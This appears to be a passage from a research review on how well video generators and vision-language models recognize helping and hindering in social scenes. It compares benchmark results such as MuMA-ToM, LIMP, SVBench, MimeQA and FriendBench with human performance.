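Changes in appearance can also produce surprise. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares models' errors when an object jumps to an impossible position and when something only changes color. In one simulated setting, an existing model's error was only 1.3 times as large for the jump as for the color change, while a new model's was 7.5 times as large. In a test of helping, the helper and hinderer usually differ in color or shape, so researchers need to swap those features between episodes, as Hamlin's group did with infants.

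Memory is another limit. In a test from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball went behind a screen and should have reappeared almost 200 frames later. The model's error was no larger when the ball failed to reappear than when it reappeared. A model could need a much longer memory than that to expect a former hinderer to hinder again.

### Can video generators produce scenes of helping?

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that make short videos from written descriptions. It uses nine prompts for each of 15 classic scenes from psychology, and the prompts leave out the outcome. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table but can't get it while a boy watches from nearby. The model has to supply the boy's response.

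Gemini 2.5 Pro judged, yes or no, whether each video showed the intended psychological event, followed the prompt, made social sense, included clear cues such as gaze, and looked plausible. The score is the percentage of these five criteria met.

| Generator | All 15 scenes | Simple helping | Costly helping | Helping based on what someone can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 62.2 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
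| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 75.0 | 53.3 |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 55.6 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 33.3 |

OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored highest overall, but not on simple helping. Each scene had only nine prompts, so the gap between Sora 2 Pro and Hailuo 02 is about three yes-or-no judgments. The scores also don't measure how often somebody helped. A realistic video in which the boy just watches could still score 40% for following the prompt and looking plausible.

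Ten people checked Gemini's judgments on 160 videos. They were more lenient than Gemini about visual quality but stricter about whether the video showed the right event and made social sense. Gemini's scores may therefore have been too high on the criteria most relevant to helping. Judging the videos also requires recognizing help, and the same model did poorly when agents competed in the PHASE animations.

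Producing a helping scene is weak evidence of recognizing one. The prompt describes the failed attempt in words, so the generator doesn't have to infer it from movement. Many videos of someone dropping or reaching for something probably end with another person helping, and a generator could learn this sequence without learning what makes the second person's action helpful. None of the 15 scenes is about hindering, so a generator that always made bystanders help would lose no points for failing to tell helping from hindering. A bad video doesn't prove misunderstanding either, because the generator may just be bad at drawing hands picking up a pen. Peng and colleagues distinguish their test from those that ask models to interpret existing videos.

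### What would a match with infants show?

Even when the same ending surprises an infant more and raises a model's error more, the reasons may differ. For example, a new agent might hold the infant's attention because it is new, but raise the model's error because it is hard to draw. A match is more convincing if it persists when researchers change the cue that the model could be using as a shortcut, as Treger and Ullman did by replacing the girl with a ball.

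A match between a model's expectations and infants' also wouldn't show that the model had learned in the same way. The networks trained on thousands of grid episodes, while the infants saw eight clips per task. But the infants had already watched people for 11 months, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much less experience infants need.

Pepe's wall experiment would be a better basis for a test of helping than the final approach in Li's task. Infants were surprised when a former hinderer moved the wall out of the recipient's way, and to reproduce that surprise, a model would have to connect two acts of help that look different. The surprise should also disappear, as it did in infants, when the wall blocks a character the model has never seen before. A model that had only learned to associate one shape with pleasant endings would probably still show surprise.

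## Can video-language models tell help from hindrance in simulated household scenes?

People at home can help or hinder each other with words as well as actions. For example, someone who asks where the beer is may get true directions, a lie or an honest mistake. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from scenes like this. Some of its questions are directly about whether one character was helping or hindering the other.

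The first models evaluated on the test did badly, while the best recent systems score about as well as people. But these systems work from written accounts of the scenes, and a set of hand-written rules with no model does almost as well. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize help by watching.

### How the scenes are made

The test has 225 scenes, each with two humanlike characters in a simulated apartment. For each scene, a program places objects around the apartment and gives each character a starting room, an aim such as finding the wine, and a possibly false belief about where things are. It also gives each character a social goal of helping the other, hindering the other or acting independently.

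A planner then chooses the characters' actions. A character that doesn't know where to find something asks the other character if they are in the same room. A helper answers with what it believes, while a hinderer contradicts its own belief. GPT-4o rewords these lines to sound like conversation.

The characters talk in 150 of the scenes. The text gives their conversation, and the video, which averages about 36 seconds, shows what they do. In the other 75 scenes nobody speaks, and the text describes one part of the story while the video shows the rest. Shi and colleagues split the information this way so that a model would need both sources. An earlier household test included all the information in both the text and the video, which made it hard to know what a model had learned from the video.

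### Three kinds of question

A scene can have several explanations. In one, Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine is, she sends him to the bedroom cabinet, and he finds no magazine there. Jessica may have misled him on purpose or just been wrong. The questions get around this by telling the model part of what it would otherwise have to infer. There are 300 questions of each kind, with three options each:

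- Belief. The question states the character's social goal and asks what she believed. For example, John finds the beer where Mary told him to look. If Mary was trying to hinder him, she must have thought the beer was somewhere else, so she helped by accident.
- Social goal. The question states what the character knew and asks what she was trying to do. If Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, she was hindering Kevin.
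- Belief about the other's goal. Each option combines a social goal with a belief about what the other character wants, and the model picks the combination that fits.

Some questions ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely.

### When moving a book is help

One item of the third kind begins with a text in which David carries a book to the bedroom and puts it on the desk. The video then shows Sarah moving it to the coffee table. Whether she meant to help depends on where she thought David wanted the book:

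| Sarah thinks David wants the book on | She moves it to help | She moves it to hinder |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee table | Makes sense (correct option) | Makes no sense (wrong option) |
| The desk | Makes no sense (wrong option) | Makes sense (not offered) |

David's actual wishes don't affect the answer. If he wanted the book on the desk, Sarah's move didn't help him, but she still meant to help.

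The item makes the actor's intention depend on her belief about the recipient's goal, which is important to test. But both wrong options contradict themselves, and one mentions that Sarah moved the book to the coffee table, so a careful reader could find the right answer without watching the video.

### How people and early models did

Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions, with three people answering each one. Guessing would give 33%.

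| Percent correct | Social goal | Belief | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.9 | 78.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 37.2 | 93.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 7B | 45.6 | 70.1 | 37.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 67.9 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| InternVL 2 8B | 44.6 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 50.6 |
| InternVL 2 26B | 44.9 | 59.3 | 35.5 | 46.6 |
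| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 43.2 | 70.2 | 17.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.0 | 53.9 | 41.4 | 42.7 |

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly useful for showing what went wrong. Shi and colleagues balanced the scenes between helping and hindering, so a model that assumed everyone was helping would get about half of the social-goal questions right, but none of the models did that well.

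Many errors came from models treating any answer to a question as help. In one scene, Jessica sends Michael to the fridge for beer. The fridge has no beer, and according to the test question she knows what is in it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still concluded that she was helping because she had told him where to look. Most models could answer questions about a character's beliefs when the character was helping but had trouble when the character was hindering.

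Poor visual recognition caused other errors. When Mary sent Michael to the microwave for a carrot that wasn't there, Gemini failed to recognize the carrot in the video, so it could not check whether her directions were true and classified them as help.

GPT-4o scored 50.6% when it saw about one image for every two seconds of video. It scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions instead, so better vision would not have been enough. Asking it to reason step by step about the images lowered its score from 50.6% to 45.2%.

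### How LIMP works

Shi and colleagues also built a system called LIMP, for "language model-based inverse multi-agent planning". It is a form of inverse planning that uses language models in place of a hand-built planner. LIMP works in four steps:

1. Extract the actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro watches the video and lists what each character does. If it can't tell what someone picked up, it writes "some object".
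2. Join them with the text. GPT-4o extracts the actions and speech from the text, combines them with Gemini's list and fills in missing objects from context. If the characters have been talking about juice, "some object" is probably juice. GPT-4o also works out where things were at the start. For example, if someone takes a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been there.
3. Propose hypotheses. For each answer option, GPT-4o states what the character believes, what her social goal is and what she thinks the other character wants.
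4. Score the hypotheses. For each thing the character does or says, GPT-4o judges whether it is likely, given the hypothesis and everything that has happened so far. LIMP uses the probability that GPT-4o assigns to the answer "likely" and multiplies these probabilities over the whole scene.

Suppose Jessica's false directions get a score of 0.9 if she is hindering Kevin, 0.3 if she is indifferent and 0.1 if she is helping. If nothing else in the scene favors one option, the probability that she is hindering him is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.69.

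Inverse planning calls for probabilities that add up to 1 across everything Jessica might say, but GPT-4o could rate a dozen different replies as "likely", so these scores are not quite probabilities. They are still useful for comparing hypotheses, and LIMP got 76.6% of the questions right, 20 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without inverse planning, it got 55.3%.

Shi and colleagues explain the gain by saying that a language model is better at producing a lie for a character who wants to hinder someone than at recognizing such a lie. This approach requires a model that has already learned how hinderers behave. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in the scoring step, LIMP scored 33.0%, no better than guessing, and did poorly on every question about hindering.

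LIMP still got about a third of the social-goal questions wrong, partly because Gemini sometimes reported actions that never happened. In one scene, Sarah sends Michael to the bathroom cabinet for wine, knowing there is none inside. Gemini reported that he took wine from the cabinet. LIMP then inferred that the wine had been there, so Sarah's lie looked like help. Using context to fill in missing objects can't correct this error, because nothing appears to be missing.

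### Scores since LIMP

Researchers have since built several systems that do better. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends LIMP's approach so that researchers no longer have to choose which mental states to consider. It starts with the few it needs for the question. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds others or looks further back in the scene.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes PDDL-Mind, a system that relies more on an ordinary program. A language model translates the story into a formal list of events. The program rejects impossible events and tracks where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The language model then answers questions from that record. With PDDL-Mind, GPT-4o's score on social goals rose from 31% to 92%.

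*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP-ToM, the newest system. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and it treats what a character says as a claim rather than a fact. If Mary told Michael that the carrot was in the fridge when she knew it wasn't, a system that treated her statement as fact would classify her as helping.

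| Percent correct | Social goal | Belief | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 67.7 | 93.4 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 77.0 | 88.3 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 92.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 84.7 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports the highest overall score, 95.9%, for a system of the same name tested with GPT-5.4 and other models. This is slightly above the human average, but that average comes from only 270 answers and could easily be off by three points. The most common human answer was right on 89 of the 90 questions, so the best systems are about as accurate as one person but less accurate than a group.

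Models have also improved without these systems. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 alone got 57% and 85% of the social-goal questions right, respectively. But small differences between papers mean little, because scores depend heavily on the prompt and the form of the input. GPT-4o's overall score ranges from 42% to 64% across these papers, and GPT-5.4's is 76% in one and 85% in another.

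Social goals remain difficult. PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 scores lower on them than on the other two question types, and Qian and colleagues also report persistent errors on them. Liao and colleagues removed parts of the GPT-4o version of PIP-ToM to see which ones mattered. On social-goal questions, removing the separate records for each character made almost no difference, but removing the part that decides what each piece of evidence can show lowered the score from 84% to 68%. So the main difficulty was working out what a statement revealed about the speaker's intention, even when the system knew who had heard it.

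### Does the text give the answer away?

AutoToM and PIP-ToM receive the events of the video as text, and so did GPT-4o when Zhang and colleagues tested it alone. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how errors in that text affect PIP-ToM. The later scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do if it worked directly from the videos.

*SoMi-ToM* (2025) had models watch agents interact in a simulated world and answer questions about the agents' goals and behavior. GPT-4o did best of the models, scoring 82.9%, compared with 93.3% for people. These scores don't separate helping from other behavior, but they suggest that models don't do as poorly on every video test as they did on early tests with household scenes.

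Qian and colleagues used no video, and they built one version of UserHarness that used fixed rules instead of a language model. One rule counts directions that lead someone to the right place as help and directions that lead away from it as hindrance. This version scored 93.7%, about the same as people. The researchers had refined the rules by looking at the test questions but not the answers.

Adding a language model to these rules raised the score by only about two points, and the choice of model made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% alone and 95.6% with UserHarness. A high score from this system therefore reflects the rules and the test much more than the model.

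This doesn't prove that the text in the original test reveals the answer. The rules use the outcome of the search, which the original test shows in the video, so the text that Qian and colleagues used probably described some of the video. In the original scenes with conversation, the text alone shouldn't be enough, because Jessica's directions to Kevin read the same whether or not the magazine is in the cabinet. Giving a model the original text and question without any description of the video would test this directly, but Shi and colleagues don't report such a test.

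The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Once a question establishes that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, the answer depends only on whether the magazine was there. She was helping if it was and hindering if it wasn't. In real life, the hard part is often deciding whether someone who gave bad directions was lying or mistaken, and the social-goal questions don't test this.

### Do the characters behave like people?

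Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that activities generated in the same simulator resemble real human activities. That study came out in 2020, before these scenes existed, so it can't show that the characters lie or get in each other's way as people do. The high human scores don't show this either. They show that people understand the scenes, but people can also understand scenes that aren't realistic, such as animations of moving triangles.

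The characters hinder each other only by giving false directions or moving an object that the other has put somewhere. Real people can also hinder by stalling, leaving out an important detail or pretending not to know. They may hesitate or look away while they lie, whereas the conversations in this test appear as subtitles. A model could do well here by learning that false directions mean hindrance, but miss someone who hinders by keeping quiet.

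The scenes also have at most two characters. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of tests like this one, mentions that limit and calls for videos of real people in more varied situations. Shi and colleagues plan to add both real videos and scenes with more characters. A third character would make the social-goal questions harder, because the same directions could help one person and hinder another.

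## How closely do models match people's judgments of filmed social interactions?

Simulated characters may not behave as people do, a problem that films of real people avoid. But films, unlike simulations, come with no record of what each person wanted, so researchers usually ask many viewers about each clip and compare the model's answers with theirs.

By this standard, the best models range from far worse than people to better than one person judging alone, depending on the kind of model and the question. Few of the questions are about helping or hindering, so most of this evidence is indirect.

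### Rating three-second clips

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 image, video and language models with people, using 250 three-second clips of everyday actions. At least ten people rated each clip on qualities such as how much the people in it faced each other, communicated or acted jointly, and how pleasant or intense the scene was.

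None of the ratings is about help. Acting jointly comes closest, but two people dancing also act jointly.

These models can't fill in a rating form, so the researchers predicted the ratings from the models' internal activity:

1. Record. They showed each image or video model the clips and recorded the activity in every layer. Language models read captions that people had written for the clips.
2. Fit. On 200 clips, they looked for a weighted sum of this activity that predicted people's average rating. Their method, ridge regression, discourages large weights, which makes it less likely to pick up quirks of those particular clips.
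3. Choose a layer. They kept the layer that made the best predictions within the 200 clips.
4. Test. They predicted the ratings of the other 50 clips and correlated the predictions with people's average ratings.

The table compares the language model and the image model with the highest average scores. No video model was among the 30 best, but the researchers tested only eight of them, compared with 348 image models.

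| Rating | Language model, from captions | Image model, from frames |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Action involves an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The image model was much better than the language model at telling whether people faced each other, which is visible in a single frame, but much worse at telling whether they were acting jointly.

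### Why captions helped

The most likely reason for the language models' success is that the people who wrote the captions had already interpreted much of what was happening. When someone writes that a woman is comforting her friend, the language model only needs to capture what "comforting" means. The writers were also instructed to describe the people's "actions and interactions", which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge may have favored the language models.

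The researchers then altered the captions. Shuffling the words did not significantly change the models' scores on six of the eight ratings, while removing the nouns or the verbs lowered the scores on most of them. The language models seem to have relied mainly on which words were present. Knowing the words alone wouldn't be enough to identify a helper, because "the boy helps the girl" and "the girl helps the boy" contain the same ones.

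Garcia and colleagues got different results when they used the same method to predict the brain activity of four people who had watched the clips. On average, language models did no better than image or video models in any brain region the researchers examined. Many image models predicted activity in areas for objects and places about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Predictions were much poorer in areas that respond to social interaction, although video models did better than image models in several of the areas that process movement and bodies. No model matched both the ratings and the brain activity.

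### Training models on human judgments

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tried to close the gap by training video models on human judgments. To measure how similar the same 250 clips seemed to people, they gave 245 participants an odd-one-out task like Yun and Lu's and collected 49,484 answers.

To find the noise ceiling, the researchers split the answers in half and checked how well the similarities from one half predicted those from the other. They then corrected for the smaller amount of data in each half. The resulting R² was 0.213, so even a perfect model could be expected to explain only about 21% of the variation in the measured similarities.

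Much of the other 79% of the variation is chance rather than disagreement between people, because the 50 test clips had only 368 judgments spread over 637 pairs, or fewer than two per pair on average. The 21% also looks low because it is a squared correlation. The correlation itself is 0.46, which is the number to compare with Yun and Lu's ceiling of 0.81 for moving triangles.

| Model | R² | Share of the noise ceiling |
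|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, trained on human judgments | 0.172 | 81% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on human judgments | 0.165 | 77% |
| Best language model, from captions | 0.134 | 63% |
| Best video model without this training | 0.124 | 58% |
| V-JEPA 2 without this training | 0.086 | 40% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 without this training | 0.058 | 27% |

V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are video models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos. Garcia and Isik adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters. If people had paired clips A and B and rejected C, the model incurred this penalty:

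penalty = max(0, distance from A to B − distance from A to C + 0.2)

The distance between two clips is how much they differ in the model's internal representation. The penalty is zero when clip C is at least 0.2 farther from clip A than clip B is. A second penalty, applied less often, compares the distances among 24 clips with people's judgments of how similar those clips are.

The models were trained on 200 clips and tested on the other 50, so they had not simply memorized the answers. A model trained on similarities between captions instead of human judgments reached only 0.123, so people seem to notice something in the clips that the captions leave out.

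The training on human judgments also helped with the PHASE animations. Garcia and Isik trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2.1's representations of 400 animations and tested it on 100 others. With the training on human judgments, its accuracy rose from 55% to 81%, close to the 83% agreement among people. Unlike SIMPLE and SocialGNN, which received the exact positions of the shapes, this system worked from the pixels. But the classifier still needed hundreds of labeled animations, and the overall score doesn't show whether it could tell a tug-of-war from teamwork.

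Similarity judgments are also only a rough guide to whether people see helping in a clip. People might group two clips because both show someone lifting a box, even if a second person helps in one and hinders in the other.

### GPT-4V and film scenes

A vision-language model did much better in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, by Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025). They used 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, and 468 still images taken from them. They collected ten human ratings of every clip and image for each of 138 features, such as sitting, crying and being morally righteous.

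The main results come from GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than the one named in the paper's title. It received eight frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech, and rated every feature from 0 to 100. The researchers ran it five times and averaged the ratings.

The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.79 for images and 0.79 for videos. These figures pool all the features, so the model gets some credit just for knowing that film characters talk more often than they cry. Taking each feature separately gives a fairer comparison:

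| Average correlation for a single feature | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the average person | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| One group of five people with another | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model predicted the average rating better than one person did for 95% of the features in images and 85% of those in videos. Five people's combined ratings were about as good as the model's on images and clearly better on videos.

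The model was weaker on hostility. In videos, it was worse than a single person at predicting the average rating for hitting or hurting someone, physical aggression, harassing someone and ignoring someone. Ignoring someone had the lowest correlation of any feature, at 0.27. "Wanting something" was also weak, and an observer who can't tell what someone wants will have trouble recognizing help. Santavirta and colleagues don't single out any prosocial feature as weak in videos, but they don't discuss helping separately.

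The researchers suggest that OpenAI's content filters may have affected the ratings of disturbing scenes. The filters probably aren't the whole explanation. With still images, the model's ratings of hitting or hurting someone were better than a single person's, and its ratings of physical aggression were only slightly worse. Eight frames from a ten-second clip are more than a second apart, so a slap can easily fall between two of them.

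The model also tended to give lower ratings than people did when a feature was only faintly present. This could make it harder for the model to recognize hindrance, which is often subtle.

### How both studies can be right

Garcia's group found a large gap between models and people, and Santavirta's found a small one. The most important difference between the studies is probably the kind of model they tested. Most of the image and video models in the first study had little or no training on language, and the language models worked from people's descriptions of the clips. GPT-4.1 can process the frames and also use what it learned from text about how people behave. Its success fits the earlier finding that training on language helps.

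The studies also obtained ratings in different ways. Santavirta and colleagues asked the model for its ratings directly, while Garcia and colleagues predicted ratings from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, fitted on only 200 clips. A model might contain the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

The film scenes may have been easier too. Directors stage them so that an audience will understand what is happening, and the transcript gave the model the dialogue. Its training data may also have included text about some of the films.

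The two studies set different standards. Garcia and colleagues compare models with the noise ceiling, while Santavirta and colleagues emphasize the comparison with one person. GPT-4.1 also falls short on videos when they compare it with groups of five people.

Santavirta and colleagues analyzed the brain scans of 97 people twice, once with human ratings of the film clips and once with GPT-4.1's. The resulting maps of social perception correlated at 0.95. This shows that the model's ratings can replace people's in such an analysis, but it does not show whether the model's internal activity resembles the brain's.

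A rating of aggression also doesn't show whether the model can identify who attacked whom. Tests with questions about a video can check this more directly.

### Questions about short videos

On one older test, models score nearly as well as people. *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) used Social-IQ 2.0, which has 943 multiple-choice questions about one-minute videos of real interactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 82% right with a transcript of the speech and 79% without one, compared with about 85% for people. A small language model that received the transcript but no video got 65%, when guessing would give 25%. Much of the score therefore depends on what the people in the videos say or on which answers sound plausible.

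*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 5,455 questions about 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly on the full set, at 62%. It got 85% of the questions about visible things right, but only 55% of those about intentions, emotions, attitudes and relationships.

The questions about intentions and attitudes come closest to covering help and harm. One asks why an adult bends down slowly after finding a child under a table, and the options include calming the child and playing a game. Another asks about a waiter's attitude to a customer, with "condescending and hostile" as one option. There is no separate score for helping or harming.

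Models had the most trouble identifying relationships. They often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, or a coach and a player for teammates. Such errors could also affect their judgments of help, because people interpret an act partly by what they know about the relationship.

The scores on this test are low partly by design. The researchers discarded any machine-written question that three earlier models had all answered correctly. They also measured human performance on only 200 questions, chosen because models did worst on them:

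| Hard questions | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| People | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 |

This comparison exaggerates the overall gap between people and models because its questions were chosen for models' mistakes. It does show that people could still answer many social questions that Gemini 3 Pro could not. The newer Gemini model did better than the older one, and companies have since released stronger models.

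### Mime without words

Mime takes away the dialogue that helps models on other tests. Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in *MimeQA*, wrote 806 questions about 101 mime videos, and models had to answer in their own words. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with a human grader 92% of the time. People got 86% right, while most models got between 20% and 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best:

| Percent correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | People |
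|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined objects and activities | 28.4 | 4.4 | 89.8 |
| Intentions and behavior | 31.6 | 10.8 | 87.3 |
| Social judgment | 51.7 | 25.3 | 80.5 |
| Beliefs, desires and motives | 54.7 | 32.0 | 93.3 |
| All questions | 38.3 | 15.5 | 86.0 |

A few of the questions are about help or harm. In one video, a man asks a woman to look the other way so that he can steal her food. In another, a man tries to get his friend onto a train, but they both fall off. A model that used only the outcome might misclassify this failed help as the man pulling his friend off.

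The low scores are weak evidence that models fail to understand such motives. Models did worst on imagined objects and activities, and a model that can't tell that the mime is holding imaginary food can't recognize a theft. At least some of the errors on intentions therefore probably came from failing to recognize what was being mimed. The newest model in the comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these results can't show whether current models match people's judgments.

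### Friends or strangers?

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if two people have met before. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs playing a game in which they choose between two options, such as being able to fly or being invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other. The researchers could record whether a pair had met as a fact, which they could not do with an intention.

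The 26 models included only five that took video, and these received the sound as well. The best one, from Google's Gemini family, was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the majority vote of everyone who had rated the clip:

| Percent correct, video with sound | All pairs | Pairs who knew each other | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote | 71.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
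| Best model | 66.7 | 41.7 | 91.7 |

The model and the majority vote did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but 96 pairs are too few to rule out a real difference of five points.

The model leaned heavily toward "stranger" and needed more evidence to answer that two people knew each other, but it told the two groups apart about as well as the majority vote did. Girard and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well an observer separates two groups regardless of any lean toward one answer. It was 1.12 for the model and 1.16 for the majority vote.

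Such a bias can make accuracy depend on the mix of clips. The same model would get about 87% right if 90% of the pairs were strangers, but only 47% if 90% knew each other. The majority vote would get 74% right in the first case and 71% in the second.

FriendBench has no questions about help or harm, but a test of helping could have the same problem. The early models in the household test tended to predict that characters were helping. A model like that would score well on footage of mostly helpful people but miss most of the hindering.

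People also gained more from seeing the pairs than the best models did. Their individual accuracy rose from about 57% with sound alone to 61% with video. The best models scored 66.7% in both cases, so they seem to have made little use of faces and movement. Tests that isolate gaze or body motion can examine this more closely.

### Filmed aggression

Few tests seem to compare models' judgments of filmed helping, bullying or aggression with people's. The closest tests mostly cover violence or harmful content.

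*A³Bench* (2026) tests models on aggressive interactions, including who is the aggressor and who is the victim. Most models did worse on aggressive clips, averaging 38% accuracy compared with 51% on other clips. Across 17 model configurations, models identified the aggressor a little under half the time. Three models that saw the questions without the video scored between 19% and 25%, so the wording alone helped little.

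Yet when judging whether the behavior was socially appropriate, models generally did better on the aggressive clips. A model may be able to judge that a fight is wrong without identifying who started it, but that would not be enough to distinguish an attacker from someone who steps in to protect the victim.

In *HarmVideoBench* (2026), four trained annotators averaged 97.5%, while one open model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, scored 78.4%. But the annotators knew the benchmark's policy on what counts as harmful, so they had an advantage over ordinary viewers. Harmful content also differs from hindering. A video of someone attempting a dangerous stunt may be harmful to show even though nobody in it is hindering anyone.

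## Which step fails when a model misreads an interaction?

Suppose a film shows a woman pulling a man to his feet on an icy pavement, and a model classifies this as an attack. The model may have got the direction of the pull wrong, or it may have detected the pull correctly but inferred the wrong goal. These errors need different remedies, but a single score for the whole task doesn't show which one occurred.

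Researchers have built tests that each isolate one step, from seeing movement and gaze to interpreting a smile in context. Few of the questions are about helping, and stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. The results are therefore more useful for finding weak points than for measuring what current models can do.

### Seeing movement and gaze

A point-light display shows a person as moving dots, one at each main joint. It has no face, objects or background, so only the movement shows what the person is doing. For *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made 158 clips of single actors and 70 of interactions, and asked six models to choose among three descriptions of each clip.

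Two people got more than 93% right on both single-actor and interaction clips. The models averaged 38% for single actors and 35% for interactions, while guessing would give 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on interactions, 48%, when the options described intentions.

However, the models received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels wide, from the middle of each clip. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, and even a person might not recognize a dance from so little. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well these models would follow a whole movement.

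The models' answers were right 83% of the time for "pull up", which could easily be help, and never for "pulling someone", which could easily be hindrance. However, each figure seems to come from a single clip and about a dozen answers.

Gaze is easier to test because a photograph is enough. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, took 900 photos of a person looking at one of two to four objects on a table. They asked 111 models and 65 people which object the person was looking at. People got 91% right, while 94 of the models did no better than the roughly 42% expected from guessing. The best models got about half right, and neither larger nor newer models were clearly better.

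The researchers then examined five of the best models. Like people, these models did worse when the objects were closer together. But people also did worse when they saw the face from the side, where the eyes are harder to read, while the models showed no clear drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were using head direction and not the eyes. This is plausible, although the sample was too small to rule out a drop in every model.

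All five models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may be better at judging gaze direction. If they aren't, they will miss some of the best evidence of what a recipient wants. In Hamlin's laboratory, infants' choices depended on where the climber was looking.

A model might also detect gaze and posture but not use them unless prompted. *Spot the Ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by erasing the ball from 150 sports photos and asking people and models where it had been. People picked the right square of a 60-square grid 19% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport, and no model got above 17%. Telling the models to consider the players' gaze and posture did not reliably help. Asking them to describe each player's position, posture and gaze first did not reliably help either, and in some cases made their guesses much worse. So the models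 either read the cues inaccurately or could not combine them into a location, rather than simply overlooking them.

### Telling actions apart

A model that recognizes only objects can't distinguish opening a door for someone from closing it on them, because both actions involve the same people and the same door.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?*, tested this on 29,651 first-person clips of people handling things. In one task, a model had to pick the right caption from eleven that differed only in the verb, such as "shakes the frying pan" and "hangs the frying pan". In the other, only the noun differed. The most accurate of the three existing models they tested, LaViLa, was much better at nouns:

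| Percent correct | Verb | Noun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| LaViLa | 46.6 | 74.3 | 36.9 |
| LaViLa after further training | 80.6 | 75.3 | 63.2 |

The researchers traced much of the problem to how such models learn. In training, the model compares each video with a group of captions, only one of which is right. Leaving out a scaling factor, it incurs this penalty:

penalty = −log(exp(match with the right caption) ÷ sum of exp(match) over all captions in the group)

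The match is the model's score for how well a caption fits the video. If the right caption, "opens a drawer", has a match of 5 and the only alternative, "picks an egg", has a match of 0, the penalty is about 0.01. The model has almost nothing left to learn from this example, even if it has recognized only a drawer. If "closes a drawer" is added as an alternative, also with a match of 5, the penalty rises to about 0.70, and the model can lower it only by learning to tell opening from closing.

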